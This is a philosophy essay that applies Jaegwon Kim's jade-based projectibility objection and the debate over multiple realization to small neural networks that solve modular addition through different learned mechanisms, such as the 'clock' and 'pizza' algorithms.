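# Kim's projectibility objection and the functions that neural networks learn by different mechanisms

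## What does it mean to ask whether "modular-addition solver" is a real kind?

In 1992 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised an objection to sciences that group things by what they do. He argued that if the members of such a group work differently inside, observations of some members may be no evidence about the others. Kim was writing about psychology and states such as pain, but the same difficulty arises for artificial neural networks, because researchers have found networks that perform the same task through different internal steps.

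Suppose a researcher trains several networks to add whole numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. She analyzes four of them and finds out how they do it and what makes them fail. She wants to generalize from these four to all networks that perform the task, including those that other people will train next year. But this class is open-ended, and its members may have nothing in common except the task.

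Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number p (the modulus), and keeping the remainder. Clock arithmetic uses a modulus of 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on this task with p = 59.

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable constants, called weights, which training changes little by little until the results come out right. The calculation runs in stages, called layers. The networks of Zhong and colleagues first convert each of the two input numbers into an embedding, a list of numbers also shaped by training, and later layers combine the two lists. Transformers, one type of network, also have attention, which carries information from one position in the input to another. At the end, the network gives each candidate answer from 0 to 58 a score, called a logit, and the candidate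 with the highest logit is the network's answer.

With p = 59 there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. Two networks compute the same function if they give the same answer to every pair. A network produces 59 logits for each pair, and the highest one determines its answer, so the two networks need only agree on which logit is highest. The sizes of the logits can differ, and so can the steps that produce them, which are the network's mechanism. A functional kind is a class of systems grouped by what they do, regardless of mechanism. "Modular-addition solver" names the functional kind that includes any network that returns the right remainder for every pair.

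Zhong and colleagues found that such networks use different mechanisms. Some add angles around a circle (the "clock"), others use the midpoint between two points on the circle (the "pizza"), and a few do something more complicated. Small changes to a network's settings, or to the random values from which training starts, could change which mechanism it learned. So the researcher's four networks might all use the same mechanism only because she happened to train them in one way.

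### One function, several mechanisms

Philosophers use the term multiple realization for this situation, in which two or more different mechanisms carry out one function. The idea entered the philosophy of mind through Hilary Putnam, who in 1967 attacked the theory that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. In a passage that Kim (1992) quotes in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Putnam says that a defender of this theory has to find a single physical-chemical state that the brain of any mammal, reptile or octopus is in when the animal is in pain, and that the brain of a creature incapable of pain could never be in. He thought such a state very unlikely to exist.

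Strictly, that passage is only about correlation. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* points out, talk of "realizing" belongs to functionalism, the theory Putnam proposed instead. A functionalist identifies a mental state by its causes and effects. On this view, pain is whatever inner state typically results from injury and leads to crying out, nursing the wound and wanting relief, and any physical state that fills this role in a given creature realizes pain in that creature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* mentions mousetraps and valve lifters, which are also defined by what they do. A mousetrap, for example, can use either a spring or a sheet of glue.

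*Multiple Realizability* (Endicott 2005) gives a more exact definition. Let F be the function, and let G and H be two lower-level properties. F is multiply realizable if anything with G thereby has F, anything with H thereby has F, and F can occur with either one without the other. For the deeper variety, Endicott adds the condition that no further lower-level property K goes with F in every case. Two bodies of ideal gas at the same temperature have their molecules in different places, but the mean kinetic energy of the molecules is the same, and that is what temperature is in an ideal gas, so the difference in positions is irrelevant. Likewise, two networks that start training from different random values will end with different weights, but a deeper difference is needed to show that they have different mechanisms.

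Putnam's cases differ from the networks. Human and octopus brains differ in their biology, and the imagined Martians of this literature differ from both in their chemistry, but two networks can run on the same chip and use different algorithms. Endicott allows for both kinds of difference when he speaks of variability in "mechanism and materials", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Putnam himself went further in 1988, arguing that systems in different computational states can share one mental state. This later version fits the networks. Applying Kim's question to them means replacing the physical state of a brain with an algorithm. Kim did not make that substitution, and the argument about networks depends on it.

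Multiple realization can also occur within one system. Philosophers have argued that a single brain may realize the same mental state in different ways at different times, for instance after an injury. In a neural network, the different realizations can even be simultaneous. Zhong and colleagues often found several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm running in parallel inside one network, so "the mechanism of this network" may refer to several mechanisms.

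### Laws about things with nothing physical in common

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, turned Putnam's point into a general thesis about science. A special science is any science other than basic physics, such as economics or psychology. The reductionists Fodor opposed expected the laws of every special science to follow eventually from physics, and they held that each kind in a special science must correspond by law to some physical kind.

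His main example is Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. The law applies to monetary exchanges, in which people might pay with strings of wampum, with dollar bills or by signing a cheque. A physical description that covered all these events would be a long list joined by "or", and no one expects such a list to appear in a law of physics. Yet the exchanges have something interesting in common, which economists can describe. For Fodor, this is why special sciences exist. Even if physics were easier to do, we would still need economics, because physics has no kind that corresponds to money.

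Fodor accepted that such laws have exceptions. When one fails, the explanation lies in the lower-level mechanism of that case. An economist could avoid the exceptions by treating each physical form of money as a separate kind, but then she could say nothing about money in general. Similarly, the researcher with four networks would be fairly safe if she restricted her claim to networks that share one mechanism, but the claim would no longer be about modular-addition solvers in general.

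According to Fodor, a predicate picks out a kind for a given science if it figures in one of that science's laws. Many events consist of something being transported to a spot less than three miles from the Eiffel Tower, but they do not form a kind because no law is about them as such. Fodor conceded that this account is circular, since people who disagree about which classes are kinds will disagree about which statements are laws, for the same reasons. Kim wanted an independent reason for keeping disjunctions of dissimilar properties out of laws, and he looked for it in how evidence accumulates.

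### Green, grue and the next emerald

Some general statements can be verified by checking every case, such as Kim's example, "All the coins in my pocket are copper." The statement that one particular network adds correctly modulo 59 can be verified the same way, because a computer can try all 3,481 pairs. But nobody can check every network that adds modulo 59, because some do not exist yet, so the networks already examined have to serve as evidence about the rest. A generalization is projectible if its examined cases count as evidence about its unexamined ones.

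Nelson Goodman used an invented word to show that not every generalization of the form "all Fs are G" gains support from each F that turns out to be G. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) gives a version in which an object is "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and no one has.

Now suppose we have examined a thousand emeralds and all of them are green. We would ordinarily infer that all emeralds are green, and so predict that emerald 1,001 will be green. But each of the thousand is also grue, because it is green and already observed, so we can infer in the same way that all emeralds are grue. Emerald 1,001 has not been observed, so if it is grue, it is blue. The same form of argument, applied to the same thousand stones, therefore predicts both that the next emerald will be green and that it will be blue.

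It is hard to say what is wrong with "grue". One might object that its definition mentions a time, or that it combines two simpler colours. Goodman replied by defining a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue and already observed or green and not yet observed. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" could then define "green" as "grue and already observed, or bleen and not", which also mentions a time and combines two words that seem simple to him. Speaks ends with a different response, that induction is reliable only for properties that are in some sense natural. Kim leans the same way when he connects projection with similarity: we expect the next case to resemble the last because we take the two to be alike in the respects that matter.

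Goodman's problem concerns the property ascribed to emeralds, which are themselves a perfectly good class. Kim is concerned instead with the class that a generalization is about, and his example is jade, a single name for two different minerals. A class is a disjunctive kind if it is merely "A or B" and its As and Bs lack the relevant likeness. Observing any number of As may then provide no evidence about the Bs.

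A law is, among other things, a generalization that its instances support, and a kind is a class that such laws are about. So to ask whether "modular-addition solver" is a real kind is to ask whether what we learn from some solvers is evidence about the rest. No one doubts that the networks exist or that they add. A class of networks could support induction about one property but not another, just as a thousand green emeralds are good evidence about the colour of the next one, while a thousand emeralds in one jeweller's safe are poor evidence about who owns the next one.

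The question also matters for another functional kind in artificial intelligence, the in-context learner. An in-context learner is a network that improves at a task by using examples or earlier text in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, it gets better at translating English words into French after seeing a few English words with their French equivalents. This definition is much looser than that of a modular-addition solver, because it requires improvement but does not specify which answers are correct.

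### What follows from the label and what does not

Say the researcher notices that all four of her networks, given 40 and 30, answer 11. She predicts that a fifth will answer 11 as well, and she is right. She would be right about the five-hundredth. This looks like a splendid induction, but the observations did no work in it. Since 40 + 30 = 70, which leaves 11 on division by 59, a network that answered anything else would not be a modular-addition solver. In the same way any solver for modulus 12 answers 2 to 8 + 6. These are definitional generalizations, true of every member of a functional kind simply because of how someone defined the kind. They hold across all mechanisms, actual or possible, and Kim's objection cannot touch them. They also teach nobody anything about networks. (If one relaxes the definition to "right on 99 per cent of pairs", the guarantee relaxes with it, and which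 pairs the network gets wrong becomes something to discover.)

The definition does not guarantee other generalizations about solvers, such as how they fail when damaged or how long they take to learn. Zhong and colleagues damaged two trained networks by cutting their embeddings down to a single circle, then checked which sums the networks still got right. In the network that used the pizza, accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers that were certain distances apart, while in the network that used the clock, accuracy did not depend on the distance. A researcher who had seen only pizzas and concluded that damaged solvers fail according to the distance between their inputs would have been wrong about the clock. Both networks were modular-addition solvers before the damage, so knowing that much about a network was not enough to predict how it would fail.

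The two networks compared here differed in design as well as in mechanism. The pizza network had its attention held constant, while the other was a standard transformer. Generalizing only to networks of the same design, which the researcher can recognize without examining their internals, would help less than it might seem, because small changes in settings or starting values can change the mechanism.

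The two sorts of generalization can look very much alike. Every solver, by definition, gives the same answer when its inputs are swapped, because a + b equals b + a. A solver may also have a corresponding internal symmetry, so that a small change to the first number's embedding affects the logits just as the same change to the second would. Zhong and colleagues measured this internal symmetry on a scale where 100 per cent means that the two effects always point in the same direction. The pizza network scored 99.37 per cent and the clock network 33.36 per cent. The definition doesn't guarantee internal symmetry, but a researcher who found it in some solvers could easily assume that all solvers have it. Kim's question has force only for internal facts of this kind, which are what researchers take networks apart to find.

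## What did Kim argue from the case of jade?

Putnam and Fodor had used multiple realization to argue against the view that psychology reduces to physics. Kim accepted, for the sake of argument, their premise that physically very different creatures can all be in pain, but he thought philosophers had stopped drawing conclusions from it too early. He argued that if the pains of humans, reptiles and Martians have nothing physical in common, psychology itself is in trouble because it has no single subject matter.

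Kim began with an obvious way out for the reductionist. If Nh, Nr and Nm are the physical states that realize pain in humans, reptiles and Martians, the reductionist can say that pain is the state of being in Nh or Nr or Nm. Putnam had considered this move and replied only that nobody need take it seriously. Fodor answered that such a disjunction is not a kind. Kim wrote that calling a disjunction "wildly disjunctive" labels the problem without diagnosing it. He used the example of jade to make his own diagnosis.

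### Millions of green stones

The two minerals that people call jade are jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures. Kim asks whether "Jade is green" can be a law.

"Jade is green" looks like a law in one respect, because it has consequences for cases that never arise. The law that copper conducts electricity implies that if this wooden spoon were copper, it would conduct electricity. Similarly, suppose that jadeite and nephrite are each green by law. If the spoon were jade, it would be one or the other, so it would be green.

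Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, but then learn from the records that every piece was jadeite. Each piece is still a positive instance of "Jade is green". Yet we would no longer regard that claim as well confirmed, and Kim thinks we would be right. The claim is really a conjunction of two claims, that jadeite is green and that nephrite is green, and we have strong evidence for the first but none for the second.

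The general claim could still be true, since nephrite may well be green too, but somebody has to examine nephrite to find out.

Colour is a slightly awkward example for Kim's argument, because he says later in the paper that people identify jade by observable features such as hardness and colour. If a stone had to be green to be called jade, "jade is green" would be true by definition, and it would hold for nephrite even though the records covered only jadeite. The argument is clearer for a property that we don't use to identify jade, such as its melting point. A thousand measurements on jadeite would be a poor guide to the melting point of nephrite.

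### Learning about swans from emeralds

Kim adds an argument to show that the "or" is responsible. Suppose that "All emeralds are green" is a law and that many green emeralds have confirmed it. Each of those emeralds is also a thing that is "an emerald or a swan", and each is green. So each is a positive instance of "Everything that is an emerald or a swan is green". If positive instances always confirmed a generalization, this one would now be well confirmed. But it implies that all swans are green, and whatever a well-confirmed statement implies must be well confirmed too. We would have established the colour of swans without looking at one. (Kim uses the letters F, G and H, and the H can be anything you like.)

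Kim's argument relies on the principle that the consequences of a well-confirmed statement are also well confirmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) explains that philosophers use "confirm" in two senses. Evidence may confirm a claim by leaving it highly probable, or merely by making it more probable than it was before. A positive test for a very rare disease confirms the disease in the weaker sense, although the patient probably does not have it. If a statement is highly probable, its consequences are too, because they are true whenever the statement is true. But evidence that makes a statement more probable may not make its consequences more probable. Kim makes clear in a footnote that he relies only on the principle about well-confirmed statements. He does not assume that evidence for a statement is always evidence for what it implies, and he notes some dispute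 about that.

In *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation*, Gemes gives a simple example of evidence that raises the probability of a claim but not of every part of it. Learning that Ken is in Sydney makes it more probable that Ken is in Sydney and the moon is blue, but has no bearing on whether the moon is blue. Gemes therefore uses "real confirmation" only for evidence that raises the probability of every part of a claim's content. The green emeralds do raise the probability that all emeralds and all swans are green, because they rule out one way that claim could have been false. But they leave it about as improbable as the claim that all swans are green. So Kim's argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that enough positive instances must make a generalization highly probable.

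An objector could argue in the same way that emeralds are a disjunctive kind. Every emerald is either African or non-African, so the respectable law "All emeralds are green" is also a conjunction of two claims, and someone might discover that all the emeralds on record came from Africa. Kim answers that "African emerald or non-African emerald" is only a roundabout description of a legitimate kind. We can describe any property with an "or". The trouble arises when the things on the two sides of the "or" lack the similarity that we expect among members of one kind. We believe that African and non-African emeralds have that similarity, but jadeite and nephrite do not.

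Kim's argument depends heavily on what makes two kinds "heterogeneous". In another footnote, he suggests defining two kinds as heterogeneous if their disjunction is not a kind. This makes it trivially true that a disjunction of heterogeneous kinds is not a kind. But then heterogeneity can't explain why jade is not a kind, because we would have to know that already before we could call jadeite and nephrite heterogeneous. Kim had complained of the same sort of circularity in the case for Fodor's view. He therefore has to rely on his appeal to similarity, and things can be similar in one respect and different in another.

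### From jadeite to nephrite in numbers

A small probability model, which is not Kim's, illustrates what the jade argument requires. Let A be the claim that all jadeite is green and B the claim that all nephrite is green, and suppose each claim has a probability of 0.5 before anyone has looked at a stone. Let r be the correlation between A and B. When r is 1, the claims are certain to be both true or both false, and when r is 0, learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the other.

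"Jade is green" is true if A and B are both true, and the probability of that is

P(A and B) = 0.25 + 0.25r.

Now suppose that we examine so much jadeite that we become certain of A. To get the new probability of B, we divide by the probability of A, which was 0.5:

P(B given A) = 0.5 + 0.5r.

Once A is certain, "Jade is green" and "Nephrite is green" have the same probability, because B is all that remains to be settled.

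| Correlation r | "Jade is green", before | "Nephrite is green", before | Both claims, once A is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

If r is 0, Kim's verdict is exactly right, because the records of jadeite leave the probability that nephrite is green at 0.5. If r is 0.8, they raise it to 0.9, and anyone who discovered that the records covered only jadeite would have little reason to worry.

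The probability of "Jade is green" doubles in every row, whatever r is. So evidence can make a general claim more probable without showing that the class is projectible. To judge projectibility, we have to look at how the evidence affects the probability of claims about unexamined members. Sober draws a related distinction in *No Model, No Inference*, where he separates Goodman's "grue" problem into the question of how a generalization relates to its instances and the question of how a prediction relates to its precedents.

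When r is negative, the general claim becomes more probable while the prediction about nephrite becomes less probable. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this can happen. Someone learns that one company in an unnamed industry increased its revenue. The news supports the idea that the whole industry grew. But the company may have taken customers from its competitors, so the same news may make it less likely that a particular competitor grew.

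Real samples never make A certain, but this lowers the probability of B only a little. If the jadeite we examine raises the probability of A to 0.95, and is evidence about nephrite only through A, then the probability of B rises to 0.5 + 0.45r. For r = 0.8 that is 0.86, compared with 0.9 if A were certain.

The value of r depends on what we already believe about why stones have the property in question, so it varies from one property to another. If the property is "sinks in water" instead of "is green", someone who had tested only jadeite would be right to expect nephrite to sink as well, since nearly all stones do. The chemical difference between the two minerals hardly matters for sinking, though it matters a great deal for melting. Kim's conclusion therefore requires that the structural difference between two minerals, or two brains, be relevant to the property we want to project.

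Kim's opponents should be careful with the sinking example, however. We can infer from jadeite's sinking that nephrite sinks because both are stones, and their shared name, "jade", adds nothing to the inference. Similarly, an inference from one modular-addition solver to another might succeed only because both are small networks trained by the usual methods. To show that the functional kind itself supports the inference, we would want evidence that solvers resemble each other more, in the relevant respect, than they resemble similar networks that do something else.

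### From jade to pain

Kim uses chemistry to decide whether jadeite and nephrite are one kind because a mineral's microstructure determines and explains many of its other important properties. A difference in price would not make them two kinds. He makes a parallel assumption about minds, the Physical Realization Thesis, which has two parts. First, a mental state occurs in a system when, and only when, the appropriate physical conditions are present in that system. Second, the significant properties of mental states, in particular the laws that connect them, are due to the underlying physical states and can be explained by them. Kim says that most functionalists accept this thesis, and he finds it nearly explicit in Fodor.

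Kim's example is the generalization "Sharp pains administered at random intervals cause anxiety reactions". Even if psychologists had confirmed it thoroughly for humans, he argues, we should not expect it to hold for Martians, in whom a vastly different physical mechanism realizes pain. If the Physical Realization Thesis is right, the generalization holds for humans because of how the human brain is wired, and Martian brains are wired differently. So "Pains cause anxiety reactions" may have no more unity as a law than "Jade is green".

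In the model, this means setting r close to 0 for pain and anxiety. The Physical Realization Thesis does not justify that by itself. It implies that human wiring explains why pain makes humans anxious and that Martian wiring would explain whatever pain does to Martians, but it does not settle whether the two kinds of wiring are likely to have the same effect on anxiety. Nobody can settle that for Martians, but scientists often face similar questions about animals. For example, they study the visual system of macaques to learn how humans see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on multiple realizability reports that Kim and, more emphatically, John Bickle take the success of such research as a sign that psychological functions vary less in their mechanisms than functionalists suppose. Similar mechanisms would explain why inferences from macaques to humans work, without implying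 that inferences from humans to Martians would work too.

Kim mentions a complication in a footnote. Some functionalists use an entire psychological theory to define all mental states together. On their view, a creature is in pain only if its states obey the whole theory, including any law about anxiety. A Martian who never became anxious would then not be in pain, in this sense of the word. Kim observes that humans and Martians then cannot share any psychological state unless the same total psychology is true of both. The law about anxiety is now part of the definition of pain, so it holds for every creature in pain, but we have to check a Martian for anxiety before we can say that it is in pain. The same would happen if someone defined a modular-addition solver partly by how it fails when damaged.

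A functionalist might still insist that pain is a unified property at a higher level, however mixed its realizers are. On this view, pain is a second-order property, the property of having some property that plays the pain role. Kim replies that having the property of having P is just having P, and having the property of having one of P1, P2 and P3 is just having P1 or P2 or P3. So if Nh, Nr and Nm are the only states that play the pain role, being in a state that plays it is just being in Nh or Nr or Nm. Kim concludes that pain is the same disjunction that Fodor had refused to count as a kind, under another description. He adds that the argument still holds if the list of realizers is infinite or open-ended.

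Even someone who rejects this identity must explain why pain is fit for laws if the disjunction of these physical states is not. Everyone in the dispute agrees that, as a matter of law, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of those states. Fodor replied that we cannot swap equivalent terms within "it is a law that ...". Kim thinks this reply locates the problem without solving it. Given the Physical Realization Thesis, he finds it more natural to argue from the disunity of the physical states to the disunity of pain than to argue in the opposite direction.

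### The argument from causal powers

Kim also has an argument that does not mention evidence and rests mainly on two principles. According to the Principle of Causal Individuation of Kinds, things belong to one scientific kind insofar as they have similar causal powers. According to the Causal Inheritance Principle, if a physical state P realizes a mental state in some system at some time, then that instance of the mental state has exactly the causal powers of P. For example, the pain you feel now can do only what the underlying state of your brain can do, and all of it. Kim says that anyone who denies the second principle must accept that new causal powers emerge at the mental level without any lower-level explanation. He expects that serious physicalists would find this intolerable.

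Under these principles, human pains have the causal powers of Nh, and Martian pains have those of Nm. If Nh and Nm are heterogeneous, their causal powers differ. Since science sorts things by their causal powers, human pains and Martian pains belong to different kinds. Pain therefore divides into as many kinds as it has realizers, so it is not a scientific kind itself.

A year later, in *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock found an ambiguity in this argument. Kim claims that pains with different physical bases must go into different kinds. This could mean that some way of sorting things by causal powers separates human pains from Martian pains, or that every such way does. McClamrock grants that the weaker claim may well follow from what Kim has said, but the conclusion needs the stronger one, which he thinks is false. Astronomers who study orbits, for example, classify bodies by mass, position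 and movement, and ignore what the bodies are made of and whether anything lives on them. A rocky planet and a ball of gas have very different causal powers overall, but they can share the ones that matter for an orbit.

McClamrock also has an example from computing. While a program runs, one of its variables may move from one memory address to another, or from fast memory to disk, and the machine may compress it in the process. The programmer still treats it as the same variable, and is right to, because its role in the program has not changed. The higher-level description leaves out most of the physical detail, and it can do so without any new causal power emerging.

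Kim's own principle supports this objection because it is worded in terms of similar causal powers, which need not be identical, and similarity comes in degrees. McClamrock readily concedes the case of jade, which he calls degenerate, since there may be no interesting science that groups jadeite with nephrite and nothing else. But this concession has little bearing on pain unless pain is like jade, and the example of orbits doesn't show that pain is like a planet either. Astronomers have a well-tested theory of which causal powers matter for an orbit. Anyone who wants the same status for pain, or for "modular-addition solver", has to name a shared power that goes beyond the definition and show that it explains something.

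Kim believed that his two arguments were closely connected. Causal powers involve laws, and laws are projectible regularities. So if we cannot project from some pains to others, pain cannot figure in laws and so cannot be a causal kind. He admitted that this reasoning was rough and left the details for elsewhere. If it is right, the jade argument is the more basic of the two, since it explains why science should sort things by causal powers. In that case, the causal argument also cannot substitute for showing that r is low.

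### What remains of psychology

Kim proposed reducing psychology to physical theory one type of creature at a time, which he called local reduction. He did not conclude that psychology is a pseudo-science, because the kinds that psychologists study, unlike those of alchemists, have physical realizations.

The older kind of reduction requires bridge laws that hold everywhere, of the form "a system is in mental state M if and only if it is in physical state P". Kim restricts each of them to a type of physical structure, S:

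S → (M ↔ P).

Each bridge law says that if a system has structure S, then it is in mental state M if and only if it is in physical state P. In humans, one bridge law would connect pain with a brain state, Nh, and another would connect anxiety with a different brain state. If neuroscientists can show that the first brain state causes the second, they can derive the law that pain causes anxiety in humans. A law for Martians would need its own bridge laws and its own derivation. Kim allows that a single psychological theory might be true of humans, reptiles and Martians, but it would then have three different physical explanations.

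The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to David Lewis, who compared it to a lottery. "The winning number is 03" and "The winning number is 61" contradict each other unless we add "this week" to one and "last week" to the other. Temperature is a common scientific example. In a gas it is mean kinetic energy, in a solid, where a lattice restricts the molecules to vibrating, it is a somewhat different quantity, and in a plasma it is different again. Many reductionists consider this a textbook case of reduction that works domain by domain. But the example also counts against Kim, because heat flows from hotter things to colder ones in both gases and solids, and physicists do not treat that as two unrelated discoveries.

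One might object that even a species is too broad a category, because people's brains differ and a single brain changes as it matures or recovers from an injury. Kim replies that neuroscientists assume, probably with good reason, that members of a species are similar enough to make their research worthwhile. If people differed enormously, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's own brain, but there might be no point in studying types of brain with so few members. He calls it a "fortunate fact" that humans are not like this. Researchers who study neural networks cannot assume the same similarity, because networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms, such as the clock and the pizza.

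The philosopher Ned Block had challenged reductions that apply to only one species by asking what all pains have in common that makes them pains. Kim replies that they share a pattern of causes and effects, and that a functionalist cannot offer anything more. He sees two options for pain itself. We can accept disjunctive kinds and say that pain is one of them, or we can keep the concept of pain while denying that it corresponds to a single property.

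The second option depends on a distinction between concepts and properties. For Kim, concepts go with the meanings of words, while properties are features of things in the world. Socrates had the concept of water but lacked the concept of H2O, although being water and being H2O are arguably one property. People can likewise have clear criteria for calling something jade, or for saying that someone is in pain, even if nothing in nature unites all the things that meet those criteria. There would still be pains, just as there are pieces of jade, and human pain and Martian pain would each remain a genuine property. Kim calls the choice between disjunctive kinds and concepts without properties troubling, and does not try to promote either.

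Kim says that if pain is only a concept, it is on a par with "jade, tables, and adding machines". Tables exist, but there are no laws about tables as such. He mentions adding machines only in passing, but a network that adds modulo 59 could reasonably count as one. If the comparison holds, there can be one theory of the networks that use the clock algorithm and another of those that use the pizza algorithm, and a general theory of modular-addition solvers will consist of those two theories. Kim doesn't object to general theories of this sort and only advises anyone who wants one to "be careful, above all, with your inductions".

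## Is a functional kind anything more than the disjunction of its mechanisms?

Kim's comparison of pain with jade depends on his claim that being in pain is just being in Nh or Nr or Nm, the physical states that realize pain in humans, reptiles and Martians. If pain is more than this disjunction, it may be able to figure in laws even though the disjunction cannot.

Jaworski (2002), in *Multiple-Realizability, Explanation and the Disjunctive Move*, describes Kim as the most outspoken advocate of using such disjunctions to reduce psychology to physical theory, in papers from 1978 to 1990. Kim later argued against them on grounds of confirmation. Other philosophers distrusted disjunctions without fully explaining why. Kim quotes Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer, who wrote in 1989 that a property with only finitely many realizers might still be irreducible, because the disjunction of those realizers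 "might not itself be a basic physical property". This leaves open what would decide whether a disjunction is a basic physical property.

### Lists that nobody can finish

Fodor answered Kim in 1997, in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years*. He agreed that a disjunction of dissimilar physical states is not a kind, but denied that pain is such a disjunction. His reply distinguishes disjunctive properties from multiply realized ones. Jade is disjunctive because being jade is nothing more than being jadeite or nephrite. A multiply realized property has a condition of its own, which determines which states realize it.

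Rigidity illustrates the difference. Many materials are rigid because their atoms form a regular lattice, but glass is rigid without one. Someone who knew only about lattices could still find out that glass is rigid by pushing on it, and would then have a new structure to add to the list. A third green mineral, by contrast, would only be something that looks like jade. (A jeweller who goes by colour and hardness might disagree and call it jade. In that case jade has a condition of its own too, and the contrast with pain is less sharp than Fodor needs.)

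Kim would probably answer that this difference concerns our concepts. We have a test for pain that doesn't mention Nh or Nm, so we can recognize new realizers. But that tells us how we find out what is on the list of realizers, and pain could still be the same property as the complete list. Nobody can finish writing the list, but that doesn't show that the two are different, since the laws of nature may still settle what belongs on it.

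According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor also had an argument about scientific method. He called a law "closed" if it contains no open-ended list, as in "Pain causes anxiety". An "open" law would be "Being in P1 or P2 or ... causes anxiety", where the dots stand for realizers not yet listed. The closed law is stronger. If psychologists have studied only creatures with P1 and creatures with P2, the open law, as far as anyone has written it out, covers just those two groups, while the closed law also covers a third sort of creature that no one has met. Fodor argued that scientists should aim at the strongest generalizations that their limited evidence warrants, so they should prefer laws about pain to laws about the list. If genuine properties are the ones that laws mention, pain has a better claim to be genuine than the open-ended disjunction.

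The difficulty lies in the word "warrants", because Kim's point about jade was that any number of observations of one realizer may give no warrant for a claim about another. If the psychologists had studied only creatures with P1, "Pain causes anxiety" would still be a stronger statement than "P1 causes anxiety", but Kim would say that they had evidence only for the weaker one. Besides, as the encyclopedia notes and Fodor himself recognized, a rule about which statements scientists should prefer cannot show that disjunctive properties or laws do not exist.

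Fodor also admitted that he didn't know why there is anything except physics. In a passage quoted in *New Hope for Non-Reductive Physicalism*, he wrote that nearly everything we know suggests that immensely complicated events at the smallest scale somehow converge on stable properties at larger scales, but he found the "somehow" "entirely mysterious". He could not see how there could be regularities about pain or money unless the things that count as pain or money were at least made up in the same way, and functionalists keep insisting that they usually are not. The paper adds the example of an animal's fitness, which may come from a lack of predators, plenty of food or luck in avoiding accidents.

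Kim would see this admission as a reason to doubt the laws. Unless human and Martian brains have something relevant in common, he has no reason to expect pain to cause anxiety in both. If it did, he would have to attribute that to coincidence or to something he has not yet noticed. Fodor instead starts from the view that the special sciences plainly have laws about multiply realized kinds, and infers that there must be an explanation, even if nobody has found it. Argument alone cannot settle this disagreement, because it matters whether such laws exist, and for pain the only agreed examples come from animals whose nervous systems are related to ours.

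Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, complains that Fodor wavers between an epistemological and a metaphysical understanding of the autonomy of the special sciences. Roughly, the special sciences might be autonomous because creatures like us could never derive their laws from physics, or because the laws hold independently of physics. Kim can accept the first kind of autonomy, because pain could be identical with a disjunction so complicated that psychologists will always have to talk about pain instead.

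Franklin (2022), in *Explaining the Autonomy of the Special Sciences*, thinks that Fodor gave up too soon on explaining this autonomy. His case study is the nerve signal, which is autonomous from the motions of individual ions across the cell membrane. Franklin argues that such autonomy is real and has a reductive explanation. The example is encouraging, but Kim can easily accept it, because the ions can move differently from one signal to the next while the mechanism stays the same. Pain, by contrast, was supposed to involve different mechanisms in humans and Martians.

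### Would a disjunction explain anything?

If Mary walks down the street to buy an ice cream, we explain her walk by saying that she wanted one and believed she could buy one there. In 1991 Derk Pereboom and Hilary Kornblith asked what happens if we replace this explanation with a list of physical states: Mary is in P1 or P2 or P3, and so on, and therefore moves along a certain path. The list does not seem to explain her walk. Since laws are supposed to explain, they concluded that such lists cannot appear in laws. If they are right, the functional property has an explanatory role that the disjunction lacks.

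The argument draws heavily on an example of Putnam's. A square peg slightly less than an inch across goes through a square hole one inch wide, but not through a round hole one inch in diameter. It doesn't fit through the round hole because the peg and board are both rigid and the peg measures about 1.4 inches from corner to corner. In principle, a physicist could calculate the same outcome from the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this calculation would explain nothing, because it would leave out the geometry.

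Jaworski accepts that the list fails to explain Mary's walk, but asks whether it fails because it contains "or", because it has no end, or because it uses the vocabulary of physical science. He compares it with two other statements. The first is that Mary is walking because certain neurons are in certain states and certain muscles are contracting at certain rates. This is unsatisfying, although it contains no "or". The second is that she wants an ice cream, or that she believes people are spying on her and wants them to think she enjoys ice cream, or that she wants to see Pedro, the ice cream man, or perhaps something else. This is an open-ended disjunction, but it less obviously fails as an explanation.

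So the physical vocabulary seems to be what bothers us, which is a problem for Pereboom and Kornblith. If physical vocabulary kept a statement from explaining anything, physics would explain nothing, which is absurd. They could instead claim only that physical disjunctions never explain particular psychological facts, such as why Mary went for a walk. But these disjunctions might still appear in the laws of some other science, which is all the reductionist needs.

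Jaworski's second objection is that what we want from an explanation varies with the occasion. When a friend goes for a walk, we want to understand her motives. Someone trying to reduce one theory to another may want to know only that the derivation works. Jaworski imagines that aliens give us a complete physical theory that predicts everything our present theories predict, and more, from fewer principles. We might be content with it even if it gave us no intuitive grasp of the facts. The derivations of chemistry from physics are too complicated to follow, but no one doubts the reduction for that reason alone. He adds that if we could derive psychological laws from physical disjunctions, that would itself be some reason to treat the two as identical.

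This defeats one reply to the reductionist, but it doesn't show that disjunctions are kinds. Kim's argument about confirmation doesn't depend on our interests in explanation, so Jaworski's objections don't affect it.

### What the realizers have in common

Kim argued that pains with different physical realizers have different causal powers and so belong to different kinds. McClamrock replied that members of a kind need not share all their causal powers. He did not claim that sharing any one power is enough to make a kind, and it isn't, since emeralds and swans can both break a window if they hit it hard enough, but they don't form a kind.

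McClamrock also pointed out the reverse of multiple realization, in which one lower-level structure does different things in different surroundings. Identical stretches of DNA can play different hereditary roles at different places in the genome, and so can be different genes. Similarly, a transistor produces a burst of high-frequency noise when it switches. In a computer, the change between the voltages that stand for 0 and 1 matters and the noise is a nuisance, but in a radio signal generator the noise may be the useful part.

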